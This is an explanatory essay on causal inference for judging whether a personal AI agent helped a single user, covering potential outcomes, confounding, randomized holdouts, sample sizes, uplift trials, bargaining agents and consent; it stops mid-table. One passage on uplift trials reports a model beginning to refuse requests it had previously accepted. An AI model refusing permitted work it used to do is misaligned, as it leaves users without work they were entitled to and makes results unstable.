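# Judging whether an AI agent helped or harmed one person when the alternative is never observed

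## What it means to say that an agent helped one person

A personal agent is an AI system that takes actions for one user, such as paying bills, booking travel, answering email, shopping, negotiating or writing code. An early example is Comet Assistant, which Perplexity built into its web browser in 2025. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) found in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* that 55% of the requests people gave it concerned their private lives, and the rest concerned work or study.

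Whether an AI agent left its user better off is a causal question. Answering it requires comparing what happened to the user with what would have happened to the same user under an alternative that nobody chose. Statisticians call that second outcome the counterfactual, and nobody observes it. Agronomists, doctors and economists have worked on this problem for a century, and most of the tools for judging agents come from them.

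Ana, an invented user, has an agent handle her bills, bookings and email for a year, and she spends $9,400 on the things it manages. The agent saved her $500 if she would have spent $9,900 without it, but cost her $300 if she would have spent $9,100. Her bank statements are the same in both cases.

### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Let Y be Ana's spending over the year. Y(1) is what she spends with the agent, and Y(0) is what she would spend in the same year without it. These are her potential outcomes, and only one of them occurs. The individual effect of the agent on Ana is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If she spends 9,400 with the agent, the effect is 9,400 − 9,900 = −500 if she would have spent 9,900 without it, and 9,400 − 9,100 = +300 if she would have spent 9,100. Because Y measures spending, a negative effect means the agent saved her money.

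The idea began with a 1923 Polish essay by the statistician Jerzy Neyman on comparing crop varieties across a field of many plots, translated as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990). He gave every plot a list of potential yields, one per variety, and pictured them as balls in urns, with an urn for each variety and a ball in it for each plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, addressed the same problem for data from outside experiments as well. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named what is still called the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, and therefore nobody can observe the effect.

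Even a detailed record of Ana's year would measure only Y(1). Her agent can log every click and her bank every payment, and we could use these records to split the $9,400 by month and by shop and explain how each purchase came about, but Y(0) would still be unknown. Van Buuren writes in *Problem of causal inference* that at least half of the information needed to calculate an individual effect is missing.

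The records become useful once someone adds an assumption, for instance that Ana would have taken the same flights at the listed price. People make such assumptions all the time, often with good reason. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on feels sure it would otherwise have stayed off, because lamps seldom come on by themselves. It is harder to be sure what a household would otherwise have spent.

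Y(0) also may not be a single number. Fares change by the hour, so a person who lived the same year twice without the agent might spend $9,900 once and $9,300 the other time. Compared with those amounts, spending $9,400 with the agent is a saving of $500 or a loss of $100. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of chance variation from differences between people, differences between occasions and measurement error. It finds that reasonable definitions of "the effect" can give it different signs, even for one unit in one well-run trial.

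### Why the obvious comparisons mislead

Suppose someone could see both outcomes for Ana and three other invented users, and that Ana's year without the agent would have cost $9,900.

| User | Spending with the agent, Y(1) | Spending without it, Y(0) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $9,400 | $9,900 | −$500 |
| Ben | $7,000 | $6,700 | +$300 |
| Chloe | $12,000 | $12,600 | −$600 |
| Dev | $8,200 | $8,200 | $0 |
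| Mean | $9,150 | $9,350 | −$200 |

The average effect is the mean of the individual effects, here a saving of $200. A subgroup effect, which statisticians call a "conditional average treatment effect", is the average among people who share some recorded trait. If Ana and Chloe travel often and the two men rarely do, the subgroup effect is a saving of $550 for frequent travellers and a loss of $150 for the others. In real life, every row is missing one outcome, and problems arise from how people fill it in.

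One way to estimate what Ana would have spent without the agent is to look at the year before. If she spent $9,800 that year and $9,400 in the year with the agent, the agent saved her $400 only if she would otherwise have spent $9,800 again. Her spending could also have changed because prices rose, a child left home or an insurance policy lapsed. Holland gives two conditions for this kind of comparison: the outcome without treatment must not depend on when it is measured, and living through the untreated period must not change how the person responds afterwards. A lamp usually meets both conditions. In *Causality*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Imbens and Rubin treat the same person at a different time as a different unit.

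People rarely start using AI at a random time, which makes its effect even harder to judge. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, followed the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They warn that a household may start using ChatGPT just when a new job search makes it useful. The job search then changes how the household spends its time, and a before-and-after comparison attributes the change to ChatGPT. To avoid this error, they used browsing habits from before ChatGPT existed to work out which households stood to gain most from it, then used only the differences in adoption that those earlier habits predicted.

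Comparing users with non-users has a different weakness. Suppose Ana and Chloe, who have the most to manage, choose the agent, while Ben and Dev do without. The users spend $10,700 on average and the non-users $7,450, so the agent appears to cost $3,250 a year. In fact it saved its two users $550 each. The rest of the gap, $3,800, is the amount by which Ana and Chloe would have outspent Ben and Dev anyway:

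3,250 = −550 + (11,250 − 7,450)

The term in brackets is the selection term, which Holland derives for the simpler case in which the effect is the same for everyone. Statisticians call the general problem confounding, which means that some factor influences both who uses the agent and the outcome. Here that factor is the size of a person's affairs.

Real adopters differ from other people in such ways. Yang and colleagues report that the average person in the first group to get Comet made nine times as many agent requests as the average person who got it at general release three months later. Use was higher in countries with higher incomes and more schooling, and people in digital technology made up 28% of adopters. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites the same link between national income and use for Claude and ChatGPT. Analysts can adjust for income or occupation where they have recorded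 them, but they cannot adjust in the same way for an unrecorded trait, such as Ana's tendency to read the small print.

### What randomization repairs

When a coin flip alone decides who gets the agent, users no longer choose for themselves, so neither the size of a person's affairs nor anything else about them, recorded or not, affects whether they get it.

There are six ways to give the agent to two of the four users, and some produce estimates that are far off. The comparison shows a saving of $3,650 if Ben and Dev get the agent, and the $3,250 loss described earlier if Ana and Chloe do. But the average of all six estimates is exactly −$200, the true average effect. Chance still causes errors, but they average out to zero across the possible assignments, and they shrink as the groups grow. If yearly spending typically varies by $3,000 between people, a trial with 100 users in each group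 has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about $424, large enough to hide a saving of $200. With 5,000 users in each group, the standard error is $60.

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of this sort with 7,137 office workers, giving a randomly chosen half an AI tool inside their email and document programs. Being offered the tool cut email time by 1.3 hours a week on average. For workers who used the tool in more than half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours. The first figure is an average effect of offering the tool, and the second is an average effect of using it regularly. Rubin (1974) advised randomizing whenever possible, but accepted that carefully controlled data without randomization are often all that is available.

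None of this gives the agent's effect on Ana herself. Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data, together with the stated assumptions, would narrow it to a single value. Randomization identifies the average effect but not the individual effects. If two entries in the table were swapped, so that Ana would have spent $8,200 without the agent and Dev $9,900, the agent would cost Ana $1,200 and save Dev $1,700. Each column would still hold the same four figures, and the average effect would still be −$200. A trial reveals the columns but not how their entries pair up. Neyman faced the same problem when he needed the correlation between two varieties' yields on the same plot. He found no direct way to estimate it and advised assuming a perfect correlation. The columns do limit what the pairs can be, sometimes enough to be useful.

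An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, describes a 2023 trial by Otis and colleagues with 640 Kenyan small-business owners. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group of them a business adviser built on GPT-4, now an old model. The average effect was zero, but revenue rose by over 15% for owners who had been doing well, while those who had been doing badly ended up roughly 8% worse off. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) pairs the average with an analysis of how effects differ.

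Averaging within subgroups brings the estimate closer to one person's effect, but how much closer depends on traits nobody recorded. *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)* (Vegetabile, 2021) gives a model in which a person's effect is 1 + x + z, where x is a recorded trait and z an unrecorded one. In one version, the two traits offset each other so that the average effect is +1 at every value of x. An analyst would find no differences between subgroups, but with the spread the paper gives z, about 36% of people have a negative effect.

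A person also belongs to more than one subgroup. In another of his examples, someone scores 2 on each of two recorded traits. The average effect in this person's group is +5 when people are grouped by one trait and −1 when they are grouped by the other. The person's own effect is at least +1.

### Other people's agents, and other versions of the same agent

So far we have assumed that each person's outcome depends only on their own agent. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference, and bookings can easily violate it. Suppose a flight has one seat left at $200 and the next costs $250. Ana's agent books the cheaper seat first, so Ben, who has no agent, pays $250. A comparison of their fares credits the agent with saving $50. But if Ben would have got the cheaper seat without agents, the two pay $450 in total either way, and the agent has only shifted the extra $50 from Ana to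 Ben. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomized field trial of a sales agent on commercial websites, including hotel and rental sites, where a room booked by a visitor in one group is no longer available to visitors in any other group. The researchers recorded the dates on which sites sold out and repeated their analysis without those dates.

The size of the effect may also depend on how many people have an agent. Imbens and Rubin give the example of job training, which helps each trainee less when many trainees compete for the same jobs. An agent that hunts for scarce bargains could likewise help each user less as more people use one, and a small trial would not show this.

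A related assumption is that "with the agent" means one thing, although someone who uses "the agent" for a full year is likely to use several successive agents. Yang and colleagues ended their data on October 22, 2025, because the next day Perplexity began to roll out a new agent that performed 23% better than the old one. Comet had been on the market for less than four months.

### Four choices inside the word "helped"

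Even a person who could see both of Ana's years would have to settle four things before saying that the agent helped her.

Before judging whether an agent helped someone, we have to choose which outcome to measure, and money is only one option. If the agent saved Ana $500 but she spent thirty hours correcting its mistakes, she came out ahead in money but behind in time. Blank and colleagues found that households that started using ChatGPT spent a smaller share of their online time on productive activities and a larger share on leisure. They count this as a gain in welfare, reasoning that chores now took less time. Someone who wanted to see more studying would interpret the same figures differently.

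Whether an agent helped also depends on the baseline, the alternative to which it is compared. Holland insists that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause, and "without the agent" could mean several things. Imbens and Rubin ask what a woman who went to college would otherwise have done, such as join the army or an artists' colony. Ana might have managed alone, used a weaker agent or paid a human assistant. If managing alone would have cost her $9,900 and using a simple bill-reminder app would have cost her $9,300, the agent saved her $500 compared with managing alone but cost her $100 more than the app. People disagree about which baseline is right and about when a worse result counts as a harm.

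The time span can also reverse the answer. Suppose the agent moves Ana to a new two-year phone contract at the start of November. It is $20 a month cheaper than her old one for the first six months, then $30 a month more expensive for the remaining eighteen. She has saved $40 by New Year's Eve, but over the whole contract she pays $420 more than she would have on the old one.

The last thing to specify is the unit being judged, which may be a single action, a task or the whole year. If an agent saves Ana $20 on each of 39 bookings and then wastes $1,000 on a ticket she cannot use, it has helped her 39 times out of 40 but left her $220 worse off. Adding up single actions is also difficult because they affect one another. For example, Ana may spend what she saved in March on a trip in April that she would not otherwise have taken.

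### Five views of what can still be known

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about how much anyone can learn about Ana. The most cautious view is that claims must be limited to groups, which depends on whether every claim about one person needs an assumption that no data can check. A second view is that group data can be narrowed to one person, which depends on how much of the difference between people their recorded traits capture. Others would compare Ana with herself by switching the agent on and off in random order, but her weeks without it may not resemble a life without it. Engineers can also log what the agent did and rerun it from an earlier point with something changed, though a rerun may not capture what Ana and the people she deals with would have done. The remaining view is that an informed judge, whether Ana herself, an expert or a language model, can estimate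 what would have happened without the agent. This depends on how accurate such judgments are, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) gives some reason to doubt them, since it reports that people overestimated the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

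## Withholding the agent from a random group of users

Suppose Ana's neighbour Eli wonders whether to get the same agent. We can advise him if we know how people like him fare on average with and without it, which a randomized experiment can measure. We don't need to know what Ana would have spent without hers. People who think we should make claims only about groups add that no decision about the next user depends on what the agent did for Ana in particular.

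### The case for stopping at groups

The fullest argument for this view comes from medicine. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, imagine a doctor deciding whether to treat one patient. From data on similar patients, the doctor knows the chance of recovery with the treatment, p, and without it, q. Dawid and Senn argue that the doctor should treat if p is greater than q. In their example, p is 49% and q is 21%, so the doctor should treat, and the subgroup effect is 28 percentage points. If 1,000 such patients get the treatment, about 490 recover, and no other rule using the same information leads to more recoveries.

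Those two percentages leave open how many people the treatment harms. They fit both of these cases, among others:

| Of 1,000 patients | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Recover only if treated | 280 | 490 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 210 |
| Recover either way | 210 | 0 |
| Recover neither way | 510 | 300 |
| Total recoveries if all are treated | 490 | 490 |
| Total recoveries if none are treated | 210 | 210 |

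The treatment harms nobody in case A, but in case B it prevents the recovery of 210 people who would have got better on their own. In both cases, the doctor gets the most recoveries by treating everyone.

Dawid and Senn were replying to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who want doctors to weigh the probability that a treatment benefits a patient against the probability that it harms him. Suppose doctors treat only when the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. In case B, 49% is less than three times 21%, so they withhold the treatment and 210 patients recover instead of 490. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, likewise conclude that when the outcome is death, such rules generally let more people die. But they also call the choice of what to value "highly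 subjective", and someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one might accept the additional deaths. The dispute continues, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives axioms for decisions that take the unchosen outcome into account.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that a treated patient has a definite untreated outcome, because it would exist only if the present state of the world completely determined the future. Even then, nobody would have the information to work it out. They also raise a practical objection, citing a drug study in which each volunteer took two versions of a drug more than once. This let the researchers estimate a separate ratio for each person, but the average over all volunteers was still the better guide.

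The argument depends heavily on what counts as a similar patient. Dawid and Senn describe a large arthritis trial with two parts, run at different centres under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed from the start, and results differed between the parts even among patients taking the same drug. Dawid and Senn therefore expect the direction of an average effect to carry over to new patients more reliably than its size. A company that tests an agent on its own users has an easier task because the next user probably resembles earlier ones, although the agent may have changed by then.

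### Running a holdout

The usual way to get group results for software is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who go without the agent. The company decides who is eligible, for instance everyone who signs up in March. Software then randomly assigns each person either to be offered the agent or to go without it, and the assignment stays fixed for the whole experiment. The company may also log what the agent would have done for the holdout, without letting it act. At the end, the company measures the same outcome over the same period for everyone it assigned, including people who never opened the agent and people who stopped using it.

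Leaving out people who were given the agent but didn't use it would undo the randomization. Suppose an agent for paying bills has no effect. Well-organized people make up 60% of each group, and 70% of them pay every bill on time, compared with 40% of everyone else, so the average in each group is 58%. If only the well-organized people use the agent, comparing its users with the holdout gives 70% against 58%, an apparent gain of 12 points. Comparing the full groups as assigned gives 58% for both, which correctly shows no effect. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis.

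Withholding the agent from a random group measures the effect of offering it. If many people ignore the offer, this is smaller than the effect of using the agent. Some people in the group without it will also find a similar agent elsewhere. An encouragement design allows for both problems. Everyone may use the agent, but a random half are encouraged to, for example with a free month. Suppose 60% of the encouraged group use it and 10% of the others do, while 52% of the encouraged group pay every bill on time and 50% of the others do. The encouragement raised use by 50 percentage points and the share paying every bill on time by 2. The estimated effect among people who used the agent because of the encouragement is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 percentage points.

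This calculation assumes that the encouragement affects bills only through the agent, which would not hold if a free lesson also taught people to set up direct debits. It also assumes that nobody avoids the agent because of the encouragement. Even when both assumptions hold, the 4 points are an average for a group whose members nobody can identify, since an encouraged person who uses the agent might have used it anyway. The design fails if people refuse to go without AI, a problem that the research group METR encountered in a trial with software developers in late 2025.

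The company must also choose what to randomize. If it randomizes by task or by conversation, Ana's agent might make Monday's booking and leave Tuesday's to her. Each person then does some tasks with the agent and some without, so differences between people add much less noise to the comparison. But if the agent's work on Monday changes what Ana does on Tuesday, Tuesday's booking no longer shows how she manages without an agent. The comparison would also not reveal a slow loss of skill or a drift in her spending over a year.

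Randomizing by user can capture such effects, but it makes the data less informative because twenty tasks from one person resemble each other more than twenty tasks from twenty people. The standard correction is to divide the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With 1,000 users, 20 tasks each, and a correlation of 0.1, the 20,000 tasks carry about as much information as 6,900 independent ones.

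### How many users it takes

Suppose 50% of people without the agent pay every bill on time, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 52%. The number of users it needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.52. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,800 users in each group.

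Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of users required, so detecting a rise of one point takes about 39,000 users per group. The same number is required if the agent raises punctuality by two points but only half of those offered it use it, since the offer then raises the average by only one point. Using a measure with more detail than a yes or no, such as dollars or minutes, can reduce the number, though a few very large values can raise it again.

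### The Flourish trial

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether Flourish, a phone app, improved the well-being of 486 students. The app is built around a chatbot that talks with users about their mood and suggests activities, such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. It is closer to a coach than to an agent that books flights, but the trial had a true comparison group. Survey software randomly assigned students at three American institutions to either the app or a waiting list. Students with the app were told to use it at least two days a week, and both groups filled in questionnaires at the start and after two, four and six weeks.

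After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than students without it, by 0.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen student with the app scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it about 59% of the time. Loneliness fell faster in the app group, and belonging and resilience rose. Mindfulness held steady in the app group while declining in the other. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in studying.

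Cachia and colleagues analysed all students in the groups they were assigned to, although only 43% of those with the app met the recommended use throughout. Students reported their own use, and the figures do not quite match. The stated average is 3.49 days a week, but the averages for the three fortnights work out at about 2.6.

The evidence for a benefit is moderate. Of the eleven measures in the main results table, eight differed between the groups with a p-value below 0.05, which means a gap at least that large would arise less than one time in twenty if the app did nothing. Luck would not normally produce eight such gaps, though the measures overlap, and none would pass a strict correction for testing eleven things at once. The students knew whether they had the app, so those who had it may have felt or reported more improvement because they expected it. Two authors work for the company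 that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares.

Cachia and colleagues found no reliable differences in the app's effect by demographic group or initial mental health. On the group-only view, every student like those in the trial should therefore get the same advice, that the app will probably help a little.

### Keeping the holdout after launch

Six weeks may be too short, because novelty often makes people use a new feature heavily at first. Spotify's *What is a Holdback?* gives the example of a 3% gain in a two-week test that shrinks to 1% after three months. To detect such a decline, a company can keep 1% to 5% of users on the old version after everyone else has the new one. Spotify calls this group a holdback.

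A company can also withhold a series of changes from the same people. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports cases in which features that each did well in their own test made the product worse in combination. This matters for agents because their makers keep adding abilities. An agent might gain a shopping tool in spring and a memory in summer, each useful alone, and then buy too much because it remembers everything the user briefly wanted. Separate tests could miss this if each ended before the next feature arrived.

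Whether a 1% holdout is large enough depends on how many users the product has. *The Missing Arm*, a tianpan.co blog essay on testing AI features, calls a holdout of that size "statistically useless" for most such features, while Spotify considers it workable for products with millions of users. With 50,000 users, a 1% holdout contains 500 people, enough to detect a change of about 6 percentage points from a starting level of 50%. With ten million users, it contains 100,000 people, enough to detect a change of less than half a percentage point.

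People in a long holdout miss improvements, so Spotify recommends a fixed end date and notes that most organizations exempt bug fixes and legal requirements from the holdout. Some users also leave over the months, and the two groups may stop being comparable. If the holdout stays on an old version, that version becomes less and less like the current product. For an agent, it is cleaner to make the long-term comparison with no agent at all, although life without one also changes as shops and banks adapt to customers who have agents.

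### Comparing one version with another

Once an agent is on the market, its maker tends to test new versions against old ones. Suppose 54% of users with the new version pay their bills on time, against 52% with the old one. If 56% would pay on time without any agent, both versions make things worse, but the test shows only that the new version is better than the old. *The Missing Arm* argues that most companies with AI features have run only this sort of test. It offers no data for that claim, but such a test still can't show whether an agent is better than none. The essay proposes two further comparisons, one with the feature removed and one with a simple non-AI substitute. It says that comparing the agent with a cheaper model does not serve the same purpose.

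PULSE, a method for testing agent designs, shows both the value and the limits of comparing versions of an agent. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, used it on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with more than 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. They randomized versions by conversation, so the same person could use several, and asked users to rate the agent's work from one to five stars. Changing the underlying language model had the largest effect. Satisfaction was 5.9% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. All three models are now old. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by about 3%. Making the agent summarize its memory sooner saved money without a detectable effect on ratings.

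Only about 5% of sessions got a rating, so Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict ratings from signs such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent's code went into the user's project. They then corrected the predictions with the real ratings. Suppose rated sessions average 4.0 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.1 for them and 3.9 for the unrated ones. The prediction for unrated sessions is 0.2 stars lower, so the corrected average is 4.0 + (3.9 − 4.1) = 3.8. The method gives this 0.2-star adjustment less weight when the model predicts badly.

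This narrowed the margins of error by about 40% on average. For the first pair of models, the range shrank from between −4% and +12% to between +2% and +8%, making an inconclusive result clear. The correction is sound if rated and unrated sessions differ only by chance. But people who choose to rate may differ from those who don't in ways the model cannot detect, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with actual ratings.

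The ratings also disagreed with standard tests. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching kinds of task. This disagreement is a good reason to test agents with people, but every session used an agent, so PULSE cannot show whether OpenHands saved anyone time.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, has the same gap. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group used an ordinary chatbot, a second used one that remembered earlier conversations, and a third used one with a profile drawn from a questionnaire. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot from day to day and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalization made no detectable difference to any of these measures.

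Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but randomization supports only the comparisons between the three chatbots. No group went without a chatbot, so the rise is a before-and-after comparison, and the daily change of topic or growing familiarity with the questions could have contributed to it. The same caution applies to one of their more worrying results, that people in two of the groups ended the week less comfortable asking other people for advice.

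After the first conversation, people with either personalized chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. In the questionnaire group, about half of that gap had closed by the fifth day, a change that a single session would have missed. The memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that first day, so its gap must have come from something else, probably its instructions to personalize. The null results don't rule out small effects. The researchers had planned for 380 people in each group, to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, and ended with about 330.

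### When the comparison group has AI too

The problems are worse in trials that measure uplift, the gain in speed or quality that people get from AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials, many of them on biological risks. The trials ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people split into two equal groups can detect a rise from 50% to about 75%, but not a much smaller one.

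Researchers have to decide which tools the comparison group may use. An expert pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI assistants, so a trial of an assistant measures its advantage over whatever tools the comparison group has. Keeping people to their assigned group is also difficult. In a drug trial the comparison group usually cannot get the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. If AI helps and some of the comparison group use it secretly, the trial will understate the benefit. Some of the experts monitor the comparison group's use of AI, lend out restricted laptops, or let participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they used it.

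The agent may also change during the trial. One expert found that a model began refusing requests it had previously accepted, even though its name hadn't changed. According to Paskov and colleagues, if an update reaches all the participants with AI at once, the comparison remains fair, but it measures a changing product. If only some of them get the new version, the trial no longer tests a single treatment. Keeping the version fixed would solve this, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

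Researchers also cannot hide from people whether they are using AI, so expectations become part of the measured effect. They can, however, keep graders from knowing who had it. Users get better with practice, so a result may be out of date within months. One expert suggested using phased launches more. A company that cannot give everyone a new agent on the same day could choose the order at random and use those still waiting as a comparison group, at little extra cost.

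### When agents bargain with each other

Bargaining violates the assumption of no interference even more directly than bookings do, because a buyer's saving is a seller's loss. Suppose used bicycles sell for $200 when neither side has an agent. A seller's agent raises the price by $20, a buyer's agent lowers it by $20, and if both sides have one, the price is $200 again. A company gives agents to a random half of the sellers and a random half of the buyers. Sellers with agents get $210 on average and sellers without them get $190, so the agent seems to be worth $20 a sale. Buyers with agents also seem to save $20. But if everyone had an agent, every bicycle would sell for $200, the same price as if nobody had one.

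In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a week-long classified marketplace for staff at its San Francisco office. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and their deals totaled just over $4,000, or roughly $22 each. Sellers with the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item on average than those with the weaker Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that consumers with less capable agents can lose significant sums to stronger ones.

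These are again comparisons of one agent with another, so they do not show whether a person with Haiku did worse than someone haggling without help, but they do show that an agent's value depends on who else has one. The usual remedy is to randomize whole markets, giving agents to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. AI Directory reports that Anthropic ran four versions of its market with different mixes of models. This comes closer to that design, but four runs with the same colleagues are far too few for a statistical comparison of markets.

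Another approach compares the agent with a theoretical standard. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares the deals that agents reach in supply chains with those that game theory predicts for fully rational bargainers. The comparison separates value that an agent creates from value that it gives to the other side or destroys through delay. This method doesn't require withholding the agent from anyone, but it does require knowing what each side would gain from a deal, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

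### Consent

Participants in the academic trials knew they were in a study. Akbulut and colleagues told their participants afterwards which chatbot they had used and offered to delete their data, and one person accepted. Users in the PULSE study had agreed to the collection of usage statistics, which is weaker consent than agreeing to a particular experiment. Companies often don't notify users of specific tests.

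In March 2026 a paying user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, objected to unannounced tests on a tool used for work. Readers disagreed about the complaint when ramoz (2026) posted it to the programmers' forum Hacker News as *Please do not A/B test my workflow*. One reader saw nothing wrong with A/B tests (randomized comparisons of two versions) in themselves, and thought the complaint went too far in comparing these tests to Meta's experiments on its users. But the same reader considered it unacceptable to make a model much less effective for a test, as seemed to have happened here. Another thought language models were a special case because their results are already hard to reproduce.

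The objection is stronger for agents than for the layout of a web page. Someone whose agent suddenly performs worse may spend hours checking their own work for mistakes, or miss a deadline. Taking the agent away from people who have organized their work around it can also do real damage, while people who never had it lose nothing they were relying on.

Telling people everything can weaken the measurement, since those who learn they are in the holdout may find another agent. A company can reduce this conflict between openness and measurement by asking for general consent in advance, limiting how much worse any version may be, and explaining the test once it is over. It can also let people opt out before the random assignment, which keeps the comparison fair but limits the result to the kind of people who agreed to take part. If people leave after the assignment because they dislike the version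 they got, the groups are no longer alike, and the company is again comparing people who made different choices.

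## From group results to an estimate for one person

If the average saving in a holdout experiment is $200, that is the estimate for every user, including frequent flyers and people who never travel. The company behind the agent knows much more about each user, because the agent handles their bookings, bills and email. Many statisticians think this information can turn a group result into a much better estimate for one person.

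### Estimating the effect for people like Ana

The simplest method uses two models. After a randomized trial, an analyst fits one model to the users with the agent, to predict their yearly spending from recorded traits, and another to the users without it. Suppose the only trait is t, the number of trips a person takes in a year, and the models are:

With the agent: 5,400 + 400t

Without the agent: 5,200 + 450t

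Subtracting gives an effect of 200 − 50t. People who take ten trips a year, as Ana does, spend $300 less with the agent, while people who take two spend $100 more. Real models use dozens of traits, but the subtraction is the same.

Small errors in the two models can be larger than the difference between their predictions. For ten trips, the models predict $9,400 with the agent and $9,700 without it. If the true cost is 2% above the first prediction and 2% below the second, the predicted saving of $300 is actually a loss of $82. Kallus (2022) notes in *What's the Harm?* that differences in effects are often subtler than differences in the outcomes themselves, which can obscure them.

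Causal forests, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed, search directly for differences in the agent's effect. A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which divides users by yes-or-no questions about their traits, such as whether they take more than six trips a year. At each step, the algorithm picks the question that makes the effect differ most between the two sides. It estimates the effect in each final group by subtracting the average spending of users without the agent from that of users with it. To keep chance differences from distorting the estimates, it chooses the questions with one part of the data and calculates the effects with another. Each tree uses a different random sample, and the forest's estimate for Ana gives the most weight to the users who most often end up in her group.

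Adding traits makes the people in the group more like Ana but leaves fewer of them. The trial described earlier, with 5,000 users in each arm, had a standard error of $60. If the analyst divides the users into twenty equal groups, each has 250 users per arm, and the standard error within a group rises to about $268. Running twenty separate tests at the usual 5% level also creates a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

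In *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, Lei and Candès (2020) tested causal forests on simulated data with known true effects. The 1,000 simulated people had either ten or a hundred traits, only two of which mattered. In all eight versions of the test, the forest's 95% intervals contained the true subgroup effect less than 95% of the time, and they missed it more often when there were a hundred traits.

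### Why the estimate is still an average

An estimate of $300 could be exactly right for the average person who takes ten trips a year and still be $200 too low for Ana, who saved $500 in the invented table.

The estimate could be much further off for others. Suppose the savings of people with Ana's traits follow a bell curve with a mean of $300 and a standard deviation of $600. A very large trial might narrow the estimate of the mean to between $280 and $320. Only about 3% of these people save an amount in that range, and 31% lose money. Lei and Candès warn against reading an interval for a subgroup effect as an interval for one person's effect. The $600 standard deviation is also invented, and the trial could not measure it, because it depends on each person's outcomes both with and without the agent, and the trial observes only one of them.

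Analysts can't check the prediction for Ana, even with later data, because nobody finds out what she would have spent without the agent. They can only check predictions for groups. They might take the tenth of users with the largest predicted savings, $600 on average, and compare spending between those who had the agent and those who did not. If the group with the agent spent $580 less per person, the predictions are about right on average. But the difference would also be $580 if half of these users saved $1,160 and the other half saved nothing.

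The subgroup effect and the individual effect are the same only if everyone with the same recorded traits responds in the same way. Dawid and Senn think this happens only in fully deterministic systems that we completely understand. An agent that always applies the same 5% discount code to a purchase its user would have made anyway comes close to such a system, but an agent that negotiates, plans trips and changes what its user wants to buy does not.

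### How many people an agent could be harming

Group results place firm limits on individual effects. Suppose a randomized trial shows that 60% of people do well with an agent, for instance by paying every bill on time, and 50% do well without it, so the average effect is +10 percentage points. Here, a person is "helped" if they would do well only with the agent and "harmed" if they would do well only without it, although people dispute whether every worse result is a harm.

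Out of 100 people, let h be the number harmed. Of the 50 people who do well without the agent, h are harmed by it and the other 50 − h do well either way. Of the 60 who do well with it, those same 50 − h would have done well anyway, so the number helped is 60 − (50 − h), or 10 + h. The remaining 40 − h people do badly either way. None of these numbers can be negative, so h is between 0 and 40, and the number helped is between 10 and 50.

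If the agent harms as few people as possible, the 100 people divide as follows:

| | Do well without it | Do badly without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do well with it | 50 | 10 | 60 |
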